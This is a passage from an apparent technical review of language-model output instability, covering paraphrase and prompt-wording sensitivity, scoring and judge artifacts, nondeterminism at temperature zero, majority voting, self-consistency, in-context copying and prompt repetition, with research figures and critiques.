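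### Rewording the instruction

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks from three benchmarks. For 25 tasks, they had GPT-3.5 write an average of about 200 versions of each task's instruction, then removed the 10–16% that a human checker found faulty. For the other 14, they used paraphrases written by people. The main comparison covered 16 instruction-tuned models, and a smaller one covered OpenAI's models.

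One study used Kendall's W to measure how well model rankings agreed when the instruction was reworded. W is 1 if every instruction gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. On ten simple language tasks, such as finding a rhyming word, W was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder reasoning tasks, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. A version of T0 ranked first of 11 models on a reasoning task with one instruction and ninth with another.

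Some of this variation is due to chance, because each instruction was tested on only 100 items. But the choice of instruction made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks.

Small edits to a prompt could have large and opposite effects on different models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-Large by 28% on average and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger version of the same model, by 46%. A wording that works well for one size of a model may therefore fail for a larger one.

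### Rewording the question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked at individual answers as well as scores. They tested 13 models: four from OpenAI, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and seven Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from two factual tests, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two maths tests, GSM8K and MATH-500.

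GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone". The researchers removed any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that both versions asked for exactly the same information and another model found that each version implied the other. The models under test then answered in their own words with deterministic decoding, so random sampling couldn't explain the differences between their answers.

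Average accuracy mostly changed by less than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. The results for individual questions varied much more:

| Model and test | Accuracy, original wording | Average over all wordings | Right on every wording | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% | 3.1% |
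| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 58.3% | 22.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9% | 55.4% | 38.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 7.0% | 23.1% |

The last row is a real case of the pattern in the invented example. Qwen3 1.7B scores 16.9% both on the original wording and when we take the most common result for each question, yet the result changed for 23.1% of the questions. Some of these changes involved the factual tests' "not attempted" category, for example when the model declined to answer instead of answering wrongly. The maths tests have no such category, so the 23.3% for Qwen3 0.6B on MATH-500 means that nearly a quarter of its answers changed between right and wrong.

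Faghih and colleagues report that up to 47% of question sets contained conflicting results, but their detailed tables imply higher rates. GPT-4.1 got 94% of GSM8K questions right in the original wording but only 70% right in every wording, so at least 24% of the sets must contain a conflict, while the main table gives 15%.

### How much of this is bad paraphrasing?

Even a few faulty paraphrases could greatly reduce the number of questions that a model gets right in every wording. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. If the other 7.6% were real changes of meaning, scattered at random, a question with eight paraphrases would have only a 53% chance (0.924⁸) of having no faulty ones. GPT-4.1's 70% may therefore reflect the quality of the paraphrases as much as the model itself.

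Faghih and colleagues also repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter that required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase too. This raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose from 17.7% to 18.8% for Qwen3 0.6B. Poor paraphrases therefore seem to account for a third to a half of the strongest models' small mismatch rates on GSM8K, but evidently don't explain the instability of the small models.

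Paraphrases that change a question's content are a bigger problem in simpler studies. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) reworded about 600 school science questions and found that two models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points of accuracy. But the checks on the paraphrases covered only things like length and whether the text had changed, and manual inspection found some that added or left out information.

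### Larger and newer models

Early evidence suggested that larger models were no more stable across prompts than smaller ones. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites a study of Llama 2 chat models in which the standard deviation of scores across prompts was slightly higher for the version with 70 billion parameters (0.156) than for the one with 7 billion (0.133). The larger model scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst.

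Faghih and colleagues found that size did help in the Qwen3 family. The mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest. Letting the models reason at length before answering also helped in maths. Qwen3 32B got 93.6% of MATH-500 questions right in every wording with reasoning, and 76.7% without it. But on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, the same model's mismatch rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5% with reasoning. This makes sense if reasoning lets a model recover from an unhelpful wording but doesn't supply a fact it can't recall.

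All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe the strongest current systems. One experiment on more recent models found no average effect of wording, although it reworded the models' reasoning and not their prompts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied why models often choose to attend to a person or animal in little danger before saving an object about to be ruined. The models' reasoning often included statements such as "living beings come before property". In three Qwen models, replacing these statements with neutral ones made the choice 10 to 15 points less common, but paraphrasing them didn't reduce it on average. Individual choices could still have changed in both directions, as they did in the work of Faghih and colleagues.

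### Does rigid scoring create the effect?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring. If a reworded prompt leads a model to phrase a correct answer differently, a rigid scoring rule may mark it wrong. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per test, and compared the usual scoring rules with a language model that judged whether each response matched the correct answer.

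For Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, accuracy on the ARC Challenge science test ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates when answers were scored by comparing the probabilities of the options. Guessing would get about 25%, so under some templates this scoring method apparently detected none of the model's knowledge. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with this method and about half a point when a judge scored the answers.

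The rankings of the models also became more consistent. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings from different templates, where 1 means identical rankings. For the last column, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates.

| Test | Ranking agreement, usual rule | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions with both right and wrong answers |
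|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 14% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 48% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 34% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 32% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 12% |

MATH is a useful control. Its usual rule already recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and switching to the judge made almost no difference.

These results are good evidence that rigid marking rules exaggerate the effect of wording on scores. The figures from Sclar and colleagues may be exaggerated in this way, since they mostly compared the probabilities of the options. Rigid marking is less likely to explain the changes in ranking that Mizrahi and colleagues found. They required an exact match on the reasoning tasks, but the rankings were least consistent on the simple language tasks, where they used the benchmark's own marking program.

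But Hua and colleagues go too far when they say that the human marking shows "minimal impact" on correctness. The template changed whether the answer was right for 27% of the questions across all six tests, and for almost half of those in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. People marked the complete answers, so rigid scoring can't be the reason. Faghih and colleagues also accepted answers in any wording and found that averages stayed steady while individual answers changed, though they reworded the questions and not the templates. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wording has a small effect on a recent model's average score, if the scoring is good, and a larger effect on which questions the model gets right.

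Language models used as judges also give verdicts that depend on how the judging instructions are worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models a range of judging prompts, each in five versions. They measured agreement between the versions with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the models graded the correctness of answers from 1 to 5, κ averaged 0.47, compared with 0.89 when the same prompt was repeated and 0.80 when people worked from reworded instructions.

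This doesn't undermine Hua and colleagues' main result, because they used the same judging prompt throughout, their judge only had to decide whether an answer matched, and its verdicts were close to the human markers'. Fleiss' κ also treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, which makes five-point grading look less consistent than it is. Still, using a judge can replace sensitivity to the task prompt with sensitivity to the judging prompt, especially for qualities that are harder to define than correctness. κ averaged only 0.31 for whether a reply in a conversation was "understandable".

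### Why wording matters

Rewording a prompt can change the evidence it gives about which task the user wants. That may explain why the wording of an instruction matters, but it is a weaker explanation for why answers to a factual question change, since both versions of the question clearly mean the same thing.

Gonen and colleagues proposed in 2022 that prompts work better when their language is more familiar to the model. One can estimate familiarity from the probability the model assigns to the prompt. In support of this idea, Mizrahi and colleagues cite a study in which models did better with instructions they had seen in training than with new paraphrases. Familiarity could also help explain why all 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on paraphrased GSM8K questions than on the published ones, though faulty paraphrases would have the same effect.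 It doesn't easily explain why changing "excludes" to "lacks" affected the two Flan-T5 models differently, because they had the same training data and the same word should have been more familiar to both.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a more mathematical account. Inside the model, each prompt becomes a vector h, and the log-probability of the correct next token is a function of that vector. If two prompts have vectors that differ by Δh, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

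change in log-probability ≈ g · Δh

where g is the gradient, which measures how fast the log-probability changes as each number in the vector changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of g · Δh is at most the length of g times the length of Δh. If training had brought prompts with the same meaning close together, Δh would be short and the answer could hardly change.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers each and g is (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5. If Δh is (3, 4), with a length of 5, the log-probability changes by 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.5. This is the largest change the inequality allows, and it makes the correct token about 12 times as probable. If Δh is (4, −3), its length is still 5, but the log-probability changes by 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. A large distance between the vectors therefore allows a large change in the answer but does not guarantee one.

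Liu and Chu measured how far apart equivalent prompts are inside 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In a Llama model with 3 billion, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that wording affects the answer because language models spread equivalent prompts apart.

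The comparison with the image classifier isn't quite fair. Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's vectors to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The distance of 70 shows that they didn't do this for the language model, so some of the growth may reflect longer vectors in later layers. A first-order expansion is also reliable only for small differences, and these may not be small enough.

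The other experiments are more convincing. Within a model family, models with a larger average bound tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Forcing the vectors for two prompts to be equal at one layer reduced the sensitivity, as expected, since later layers then had less to distinguish the prompts. The distances between vectors also suggest which edits are riskiest. On one set of open-ended instructions, typing errors moved the vectors furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, while replacing words with synonyms moved them least. Unlike most synonyms, a typing error can break a word into unfamiliar tokens.

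Neither account predicts which wording will work for a given question. Sadrieh found that a single template was rarely the best or the worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variation in results for individual questions came from the combination of template and question, and on ANLI and WiC the figure was over 70%. If most of the effect is specific to one combination, it will largely cancel out over a whole test, which fits the steady averages.

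### Testing with many prompts

The simplest remedy is to test with several wordings and report more than one number. This gives a fairer comparison, though it doesn't make the model more stable. Sclar and colleagues recommend giving the range of scores over a sample of formats. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest choosing the measure by its purpose. The average over many instructions is suitable for judging how a model will perform on whatever people type. The best score is more relevant to a developer who will pick one good instruction and keep it.

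Comparing models on their best instruction rather than on their average across instructions can change the conclusion. In tests of simple language tasks, models based on LLaMA did about as well as those based on T5 when each had its best instruction, but worse on average, because many instructions worked poorly for them.

Testers may not need hundreds of prompts. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave almost the same results on ARC Challenge as more than 100. But average scores don't show how often individual answers change. To measure that, testers also have to record the result for each question under each wording.

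A user who only wants better answers can have a model rewrite the instruction. Wahle reports that this improved results by an average of 6.0% to 6.4% in writing titles, completing text and summarising, using models trained to recognise different types of paraphrase.

### Voting and self-paraphrasing

Another option is to ask the same question in several ways and take the most common answer. Faghih and colleagues calculated that on GSM8K, this would make every model 2 to 5 points more accurate than its average over the wordings, but 12 of the 13 models less accurate than they were with the original wording. Voting therefore seems to protect against an unlucky wording, but it doesn't improve on a good one.

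Voting reinforces whatever the model usually answers, so it doesn't always improve accuracy. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly in each of nine wordings, and these chances are independent, the majority will be right 73% of the time, but only 27% of the time if the chance is 40%. Voting makes the answers more consistent in both cases, but more accurate only in the first.

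Faghih and colleagues also tried self-paraphrasing, a method that needs less computation. The model writes several versions of the question, then gives a single answer using all of them. They report that this improved results on SimpleQA for six of the seven models they tested. The table shows results for five of the seven, without and with self-paraphrasing. The last column is calculated from the other two.

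| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% → 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

The six models that gave more correct answers also gave more wrong ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from attempting about half the questions to four fifths, which raised its correct answers by 3 percentage points and its wrong answers by almost 29. For most of the models, self-paraphrasing seems to have encouraged guessing more than it improved recall. The method worked best for GPT-4.1, which gave 2.4 points more correct answers and hardly any more wrong ones.

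Subasic and colleagues used five versions of a judging prompt and combined the verdicts by voting, which made the verdicts considerably more consistent. Using all five versions costs five times as much as using one, but a selective method achieved 86% of the improvement at about twice the cost of a single prompt.

### Training models to ignore the wording

Developers can also try to train the sensitivity out of a model, usually by fine-tuning it on several wordings of each instruction. Sadrieh examined why this doesn't work better, using four models from two families. For each wording, training calculates a gradient that pushes every weight up or down. For 57% of the weights, the gradients from at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients cancelled out about a fifth of their total size.

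Sadrieh adapted two existing methods for combining separately trained models. Both discard some of the pushes that different wordings give each weight, then average only the remaining pushes that go in the majority direction. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest pushes, while Prompt-DARE discards some at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If the remaining pushes on a weight are +3, +2, +1 and −2, the ordinary average is +1, but leaving out the −2 gives +2.

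When training could change all of a model's weights, these methods nearly halved the variation in results between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training on many wordings raised accuracy the most but didn't reliably reduce this variation. Two existing methods penalise a model for treating equivalent prompts differently, one by comparing its output probabilities and the other by comparing its internal vectors. They didn't reliably reduce the variation either, and their benefits didn't carry over from the training tasks to new ones.

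## Repeated questions and answers copied from the prompt

A model may give different answers to exactly the same prompt, even with settings meant to remove all randomness. But if the question appeared earlier in the same prompt with an answer, the model tends to repeat that answer, whether or not it is right.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

At any temperature above zero, most of the variation between runs comes from sampling. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the chance that two runs begin with the same token is 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.1² + 0.05², or about 44%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that chance to 71%. At temperature zero, every run should be identical.

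In practice the runs often differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1230 and then adding another 4 gives 1230, because 1234 rounds to 1230 after each addition. Adding the two 4s first and then adding 1230 gives 1238, which rounds to 1240.

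The order of the additions varies because servers handle several users' requests together, in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control. Many people assume instead that the order varies because the processors on a graphics chip finish their work at unpredictable times, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the result was identical every time.

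A tiny rounding difference changes the output only if the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. But a long response gives many chances for this to happen, and once two runs have chosen different tokens, each continues from a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worst in models that reason at length, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different final answer. The number and type of graphics chips also affect the output.

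Thinking Machines Lab sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the team changed the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

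The eighty distinct texts did not give eighty conflicting answers. Both versions of the birthplace are correct, because Queens is part of New York City, and the test didn't measure how often the responses disagreed about a fact. The fix also slows the software. Generating 1,000 short responses from a smaller model took 42 seconds with the fix and 26 without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same kind of fix to SGLang, a program for running language models.

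Run-to-run variation can also change a decision. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request five times at each of several temperatures. A second model classified each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. At temperature zero, the classification varied across the five runs for 5–12% of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it varied for 13–24%. Some of the changes at temperature zero came from the classifier rather than the model under test, but Larsen could confirm this for only a few.

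### Asking benchmark questions many times

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question in a multiple-choice test of general knowledge ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. These are some of their results, with rounding errors of a point in some rows:

| Model | Temperature | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Inconsistent | Average accuracy |
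|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 0.3 | 41% | 33% | 26% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 1.0 | 24% | 10% | 67% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 21% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 50% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 6% | 80.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed between the ten runs. Its standard deviation was at most 0.3 points for every row in the table, even where the model was inconsistent on half the questions or more. As with paraphrases, overall accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change.

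The larger model was far more consistent, but nearly a fifth of its answers at the lower temperature were consistently wrong. At a higher temperature, agreement between repeated answers is also better evidence that the answer is right. The smaller Llama model's consistent answers were right 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 86% at 1.0. At a low temperature, a model can give the same answer repeatedly even if that answer is only slightly more probable than another.

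In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times at temperature zero, then scored its answers by three standards. When most of the attempts at a question had to be correct, GPT-4o scored 22 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing. When 90 of the 100 attempts had to be correct, it scored 11 points above. When all 100 had to be correct, it scored only 5 points above, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

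GPT-4o was right all 100 times on about 30% of the questions, and how impressive that is depends on the kind of guesser it is compared with. The 25% baseline is harsher than it looks because it assumes a guesser who picks one letter per question and sticks to it, as a model with no idea of the answer might do at temperature zero. Someone who picks a letter at random each time has practically no chance of getting the same question right 100 times in a row.

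Repeating each question this often also helps separate the effect of wording from chance. For one question, GPT-4o's accuracy across 100 attempts differed by 63 percentage points between a prompt that began with a polite request and one that began with an order. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, although such differences cancelled out over the whole test.

### Consistent but wrong

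Answer consistency measures how often a model gives the same answer to the same question, not whether that answer is right. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 unpublished problems in graduate-level microeconomics. Each problem came in four versions, with or without an irrelevant passage and with or without a request for an explanation. Each model answered each version five times at temperature zero, which gave 45,402 scored responses.

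The models were right 52.5% of the time, but their average consistency was between 0.86 and 0.88, depending on the version. Akimitsu calculated this score by subtracting 0.2 from 1 for each change of answer over the five runs, so a score of 0.87 means about two changes for every three sets of five runs. Adding the irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12 points but left average consistency almost unchanged, so asking a question again would have given a user little warning of the lower accuracy.

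Akimitsu also reports that, given the irrelevant passage, models without a reasoning mode repeat a single wrong answer, while reasoning models vary their answers. The difference between the groups is statistically significant but small. The passage lowered consistency by 0.015 for models that reason by default and raised it by about 0.017 for models without a reasoning mode, of which there were only five.

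A model can be much more consistent than accurate at high temperatures too. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 answered GPQA questions 50 times each at a temperature of 1, with no examples in the prompt. On average, 89% of its answers to a question matched its most common answer, but its accuracy was about 48%. It was only slightly more likely to be right on questions it answered more consistently, with a correlation of about 0.2.

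Agents can be consistently wrong because an early mistake determines what they do next. According to *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), 61% of a Claude model's errors were the same wrong answer on every run, compared with 25% for a Llama model. Still, for three of the four models, answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points, but left around 40% of the tasks unanswered.

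### Majority voting

One can also take a vote over repeated runs of the same prompt, just as one can over several wordings of it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model has a 70% chance of being right each time. A majority vote over five samples is right if at least three of them are. The chance of exactly three correct answers is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², because there are ten ways to choose which three are correct. The chances of exactly four and exactly five are calculated in the same way.

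| Correct answers out of five | 70% chance each time | 40% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 1.0% |
| **Majority correct** | **83.7%** | **31.7%** |

Voting raises accuracy from 70% to about 84% on questions the model usually gets right, but lowers it from 40% to about 32% on questions it usually gets wrong. With more samples, the two figures move towards 100% and zero. On a test split equally between these two kinds of question, average accuracy would rise from 55% to 57.7%, even though voting lowered accuracy on half the questions.

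These percentages have to be the chances of success on a particular question. A model that is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest also has 70% accuracy, but voting can't raise that accuracy.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win a vote. If it comes up 40% of the time and three wrong answers come up 20% of the time each, the right answer will win given enough samples. Voting therefore works best when a model's mistakes are spread across many different answers.

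Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, applied this to problems with written-out working. They had the model write many solutions to the same problem and chose the most common final answer, regardless of the working. They reasoned that several correct routes often lead to the right answer, while incorrect routes are less likely to lead to the same answer as each other.

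Compared with a single greedily decoded solution, self-consistency with 40 samples raised PaLM's score on the GSM8K maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. On the StrategyQA yes-or-no questions, it raised the score from 75.3% to 81.6%. These are few-shot results because the prompts contained worked examples, but the method doesn't depend on them. A program must be able to compare the final answers, so the method is unsuitable for most essays and summaries unless there is a way to decide whether two of them agree.

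Giving more weight to solutions to which the model assigned higher probability didn't help. Wang and colleagues got 74.1% on GSM8K with weights adjusted for length, almost the same as with an unweighted vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried seven methods of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations did significantly better than an unweighted majority vote, mainly because weighting almost never changed which answer won.

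### When the vote is wrong

On hard questions, voting often makes a correct answer less likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared how likely a single answer and a vote over 64 samples were to be right on each question in GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Single answer | Vote over 64 | Questions where voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
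| Llama 3, 8 billion | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

As in the invented test above, average gains are small and accuracy falls on most questions. These losses are less serious than they sound, because voting lowers accuracy only on questions where the model is right less than half the time, and a user who took a single answer would usually have been wrong as well. It is harder to identify these questions. Bahuguna tried voting only when a few initial samples disagreed, but this was no more accurate than always voting. Even on the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, its most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time.

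Repeated sampling also has a limit with stronger models. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 150 competition maths questions from each of three open reasoning models. The majority answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared at least once in 87.7%. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method for choosing among them would have failed on the other 57% of errors.

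Correcting those errors requires something new, such as a different method or a more accurate model. Ma and Zhang had the models write eight programs for each question, and replaced the majority answer if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Eight more reasoning attempts by the same model changed very little. Help from a more accurate model corrected more errors, but voting over that model's answers alone worked at least as well as combining the two models.

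Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights, and found that voting helped about as much either way. Reasoning had two effects that roughly cancelled out. In all ten comparisons, it made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match, which makes voting less useful. For the smaller model on the MATH-500 problems, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, where the models did best, voting recovered about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

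### An answer already in the prompt

Voting works because separate runs don't see each other's answers. When the prompt already contains an answer to the same question or a similar one, a model tends to copy it. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) called this the copying effect in *Z-ICL*. They asked two base models to label product reviews as positive or negative, and included the review being tested among the labelled examples in the prompt, sometimes with the wrong label.

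| Label given to the same review in the prompt | GPT-J repeated it | GPT-NeoX repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The first row shows little by itself, since GPT-J labelled 84.4% of these reviews correctly with ordinary examples. The second row is much stronger evidence, because a single wrong label in the prompt lowered accuracy to 26.1%. There are only two labels, and GPT-J repeated the wrong one 73.9% of the time.

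The exact percentages may depend on the scoring rule. Lyu and colleagues chose the label that made the review most probable, instead of the label that was most probable after the review. A model that writes out its answer might copy more or less often.

A model can also copy the label of an example that is similar, but not identical, to the new review. In one prompt, an example review saying that a music player "is not worth any price" had the label "great". The model then gave the label "great" to a new review saying that a player was not worth the price. When the example's label was changed to "terrible", the model's answer changed to "terrible" as well.

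This helps to explain why Min and colleagues found that giving examples random answers barely reduced accuracy. They chose their examples at random, and these seldom resembled the question, so the model was unlikely to copy the answer from any particular one. When Lyu and colleagues used the examples most similar to each question, random answers reduced accuracy far more.

They also found a way to use similar examples without the copying. They used the sentences next to the similar ones in the source text, and labelled them at random with synonyms of the permitted answers, such as "good" and "bad" for "great" and "terrible". On six datasets, GPT-J averaged 61.0% with no examples, 58.5% with similar sentences and random labels, and 65.8% with both changes. Randomly labelled examples can thus improve on a zero-shot prompt, as long as the model doesn't copy their labels.

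### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes attention heads that do this kind of copying. If token A was followed by token B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat", then "on", and so on through the sentence. This works for any tokens, including random sequences that never occurred in training.

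Suppose a prompt contains a question followed by "Answer: Raphael", then the same question followed by "Answer:". An induction head would favour "Raphael", even if the correct answer is "Titian". But in a few-shot prompt "Answer:" follows every question, so a head that matched only the last token could copy any of the answers. To pick the answer to the same question, or to a similar one, the model has to compare more of the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that these heads play a major part in learning from prompts generally, not just in literal copying.

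Later models don't always copy. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which copying and following a rule give different answers. One prompt defines four endings for made-up words: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations:

- small one gib = gib-il-um
- small many vok = vok-il-nak
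- big one zud = zud-or-um

The question asks for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Copying the endings from the "big one" example gives "wug-or-um".

Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied form, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size didn't determine which form a model preferred, since Pythia with 12 billion parameters copied, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion combined the endings correctly. The researchers also blocked the models from using particular parts of the prompt. Blocking the ending "-um" in the closest example had the largest effect in models that copied, while blocking the word "many" in the question had the largest effect in models that answered correctly.

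Copies of OLMo 2 (an open model with 7 billion parameters) saved during training show that the requested word began to matter more than the closest example somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The model began to do better than chance at choosing among the four possible combinations at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and could write the missing form unaided at about 3.6 trillion.

Silencing the heads that favoured the copied form made the models less likely to copy but didn't enable them to produce the correct form, so copying wasn't masking an existing ability. Further training a smaller model on documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions about them did create the ability. Although the task is artificial and the main comparison considers only two candidate answers, the results show that two models can use the same examples in quite different ways.

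### Examples, conversations and lone questions

The copying effect occurs only when the prompt already contains an answer. Few-shot prompts contain several, so a mislabelled example that resembles the question can lead the model to a wrong answer. In a conversation, the software includes the model's earlier replies in the prompt for each new turn, so a model that is asked the same question again can copy its first answer. The experiments above didn't test chat models in conversation, and training may have taught such models to treat a repeated question as a sign that the user doubts the first answer. Either way, answers from the same chat are not independent samples, so a majority vote requires a new chat for each answer.

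When a zero-shot prompt contains only one question, the model has no earlier answer to copy. It may still copy words from the question, such as a name or one of the listed options, but if it repeats an answer from elsewhere, that answer must have come from training.

Stating the question twice without an answer also gives the model no answer to copy, and it can improve accuracy. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven commercial models each prompt either once or twice in a row. When the models did not reason step by step, repetition significantly improved the score in 47 of 70 tests and significantly lowered it in none. The threshold for significance was loose, but chance alone would have produced only about seven significant results, counting both gains and losses.

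One explanation for the gain from repeating a prompt is the order in which a model reads. If a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, the model processes the names before it reaches the question. When the prompt is repeated, the names in the second copy come after the question in the first. On this task, repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the extra length wasn't the cause.

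*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no benefit from repetition, but it repeated only the question, not the accompanying passage. Asking GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3 the question three or five times changed accuracy by at most two points, with or without a passage to consult. This is compatible with Leviathan and colleagues' explanation, because repeating a short question doesn't let the model reread the passage, and rereading won't supply a fact the model never learned.

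The benefit also mostly disappears when models reason first. With step-by-step reasoning, Leviathan and colleagues found 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 ties, which is close to what chance would produce. They note that reasoning often begins by restating the request, so the model writes the second copy itself.

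## Test questions the model saw in training

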